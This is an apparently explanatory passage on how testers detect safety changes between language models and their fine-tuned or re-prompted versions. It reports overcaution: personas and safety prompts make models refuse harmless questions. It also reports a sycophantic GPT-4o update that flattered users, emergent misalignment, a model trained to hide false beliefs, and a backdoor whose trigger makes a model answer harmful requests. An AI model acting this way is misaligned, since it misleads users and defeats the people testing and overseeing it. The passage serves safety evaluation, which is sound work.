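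Medical models can be more or less safe than the general models they came from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two medical models with their Qwen3 parents in Japanese conversations. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight model. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and medical training did not significantly improve safety overall.

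Fine-tuning can also weaken safety in models that process speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning such models on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That figure comes from recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful material, so typical harmless data would probably do less damage. The fine-tuned models could still detect harmful requests internally, but this no longer led them to refuse.

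### Damage that a refusal test does not cover

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in ways unrelated to harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions on other subjects, such as power and social views. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains in its review of this research that such a model may still refuse direct requests for harm. Later researchers produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

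A tester who compared such a model with its parent only on harmful requests might find no shift and conclude that the training was safe. Bad medical advice is a realistic hazard for the hospital, because a few careless answers could slip into the training data. The tester therefore needs a group of open-ended questions with a "must match" rule, and should judge matches by the content of the answers rather than by whether the model refused.

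Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven. A model may answer some questions badly and others normally, so a short list of questions can miss the misalignment.

### The same model with a different prompt

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it can change which requests the model refuses. *Persistent Personas?* by Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. It compared each character with the same model without a persona, using a test that pairs harmless questions with similar-sounding harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python script and how to kill a neighbor.

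At the start of a conversation, the models with personas complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. An overall refusal rate could hide this, because the two changes partly cancel out. The team continued the conversations for over 100 rounds and repeated the test at ten points. The models gradually lost their personas and refused more of the harmful requests, approaching the behavior of the model without a persona. In conversations about the persona itself, they also refused more harmless questions over time. A single-question test would cover only the beginning of such conversations.

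Personas don't affect all models in the same way. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that positive, neutral and negative personas all made DeepSeek refuse more often. Negative personas also made Tencent's Hunyuan refuse more often, but positive and neutral ones made it refuse less. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability on 16 models, with nine wordings of each prompt. Some personas made some models refuse harmless tasks more often, but the effect was smaller in more capable models. The team thinks earlier research overestimated the effect of personas because it didn't control for other factors.

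A safety instruction can have side effects too. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a test of models that process images, with and without such an instruction in the system prompt. The instruction made them refuse more harmless questions, up to 43.7% for one model in one category. Under the hospital's rules, such a prompt would fail on everyday questions even if it reduced harmful replies.

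The form of the task also matters. The same models refused far fewer harmful requests when asked to locate something in an image than when asked a question about it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) examined why models refuse less when a dangerous question has multiple-choice answers. In the two models they studied, the choice of a letter formed very early and competed with refusal. Disabling the parts of the model that carried the letter increased refusals. A tester who compares two models on multiple-choice questions is therefore mostly comparing what they know.

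Developers also build models into larger programs, which supply their own prompts and tools. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside agents for scientific research. An agent can be both less safe and less capable than the model inside it. With DrugAgent, for example, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 70 points and accuracy on difficult science questions fell by 34.

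The paper also shows why a tester should count harmful answers as well as refusals. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, without an agent, explicitly refused 46.0% of direct harmful requests but gave harmful answers to only 2.7%. About half of its replies were neither, so the model could refuse less often without giving more harmful answers.

### How much does the wording of a request matter?

Even with the same model and system prompt, the result for a request can depend on its wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests in their standard English wording and made four other versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent all five versions to five models at temperature 0.

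No prompt version was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the standard wording showed a significant difference, and in five of those the new version led to fewer harmful replies. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the Chinese version, where replies to 24 requests changed from safe to unsafe and replies to two changed from unsafe to safe.

The results for individual requests changed more than the totals. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe reply to the standard wording and an unsafe one to at least one other version. Five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, so the team ran a null comparison, sending two of the models the standard wording five times. The text of the replies varied, but no request changed from safe to unsafe. The models that Larsen tested at temperature 0 were less consistent, so a tester can't assume that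 other models will be as stable as these two.

Harmless requests were about as sensitive to wording. Of those a model answered in the standard wording, it refused 6% to 18% in another version. A fine-tuned model might therefore match its parent on the standard wording but differ on others. Giving both models several versions of each request would help reveal this. The tester should then count requests rather than prompts when calculating an interval, because five versions of one request aren't five independent tests.

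### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A comparison can also fail because nobody has set a rule for the behavior that changes. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the fault got through testing.

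The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Similarly, many of the compiler bugs that Chen and Suo found appeared only with particular combinations of optimizations.

OpenAI tested the combined model in several ways before releasing it:

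- Its standard evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good.
- The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the new model.
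- Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this.

OpenAI released the update because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test directly compared the update with the previous version and detected a difference. But people tend to like agreement, so the fault itself raised the measure, and OpenAI took the rise as an improvement. Testing with more users would have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion.

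OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have required the new version not to flatter users more than the old one. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when the measurements look good. These tests prevent a repeat of this fault, but the next fault may involve a behavior that nobody has thought to measure.

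### Searching for differences nobody expected

Model diffing means searching for whatever has changed between two models, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Some methods compare only the models' replies, while others use their internal calculations.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 prompts from real conversations to both models and had a third model describe how each pair of replies differed. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives more dangerous advice". A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The team also tried running the replies through another model and looking for internal features that were active more often for one model's replies.

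They tested both methods on models with planted changes, including a Qwen model whose fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made it misaligned more broadly. Both methods detected that this model gave harmful advice. The harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of the new cases, or about 17 of 500, but it always came from the fine-tuned model. One method also detected that the model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a side effect that could confuse a judge.

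The other planted change was in a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Neither method found it, because comparing replies can only reveal changes that appear in them. The team later found that the model had never stated the assumption in any reply, and few of the prompts called for it to do so.

The team also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. This difference is real but not a fault, and most of what a diffing tool finds will probably be like it, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

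A comparison of the scores that the models give to possible next tokens can reveal more than the replies do, because a token's score can rise without the model ever choosing it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate

change in score = (fine-tuned model's score for a token) − (parent's score for the same token)

for every token in the vocabulary, at many positions in ordinary text from the web. At each position they list the tokens whose scores rose most, typically 100 of them, and then count how often each token appears in the lists. If a model has learned about baking cakes, "cake" may rise even in a text about something else.

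They applied this to a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One was that recipes with chocolate score higher. In a single pass, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", which ranked eighth.

This is a good result for a method that doesn't ask the model any questions, but an auditor might not have identified a third of the beliefs, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. Someone without the list would see "decimal" or "Tech" and have to guess what the model had learned about it. The result also depended on the text used for the comparison. For a belief about color words in Spanish replies, tokens for colors appeared only when the team used Spanish or multilingual text.

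Planted changes may also be easier to find than real ones. Researchers often create them by training a model on one narrow subject, which leaves a strong trace. Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data to weaken the trace. Their method still found more relevant tokens than an older method that compares the models' internal activity. The older method became less reliable as the share of ordinary text grew.

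*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a way to recover more detail by exaggerating the difference between the two models' scores while the fine-tuned model writes. This can make the fine-tuned model reproduce names and numbers from its training data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends comparisons of internal activity to models with different designs, which have no common parent. All methods that use scores or internal activity require more access than most companies give their customers.

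### Changes that appear only on rare inputs

Suppose a change affects a share q of the prompts that users send. The chance that N randomly chosen prompts include none of the affected ones is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is 3.4%, as with the harmful financial advice, 100 prompts would miss the change about 3% of the time. If q is 1 in 10,000, 1,000 prompts would miss it 90% of the time. With ten million conversations a day, that change would still affect about a thousand.

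Seeing one affected prompt isn't enough either. At the rates in Kaya's null comparisons, dozens of labels would change anyway in a test of 1,000 prompts, so one more would not stand out unless someone read the reply and recognized the fault.

The formula assumes a new random sample each time, but most safety tests use a fixed list of prompts. If no prompt on the list triggers the change, rerunning the test will never reveal it. Csmith's users avoid this by continuously generating new programs, which is practical because comparing two checksums takes almost no computation. New prompts for a language model are easy to generate, but each pair of replies must be compared by a judge that can make mistakes.

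A rare change can also be deliberate. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a hidden trigger. On their 330 requests without the trigger, 4.2% of the replies got the worst score for harmfulness, compared with 1.8% for the original model. With the trigger, the rate rose to 63.3%. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found the model almost as safe as the original.
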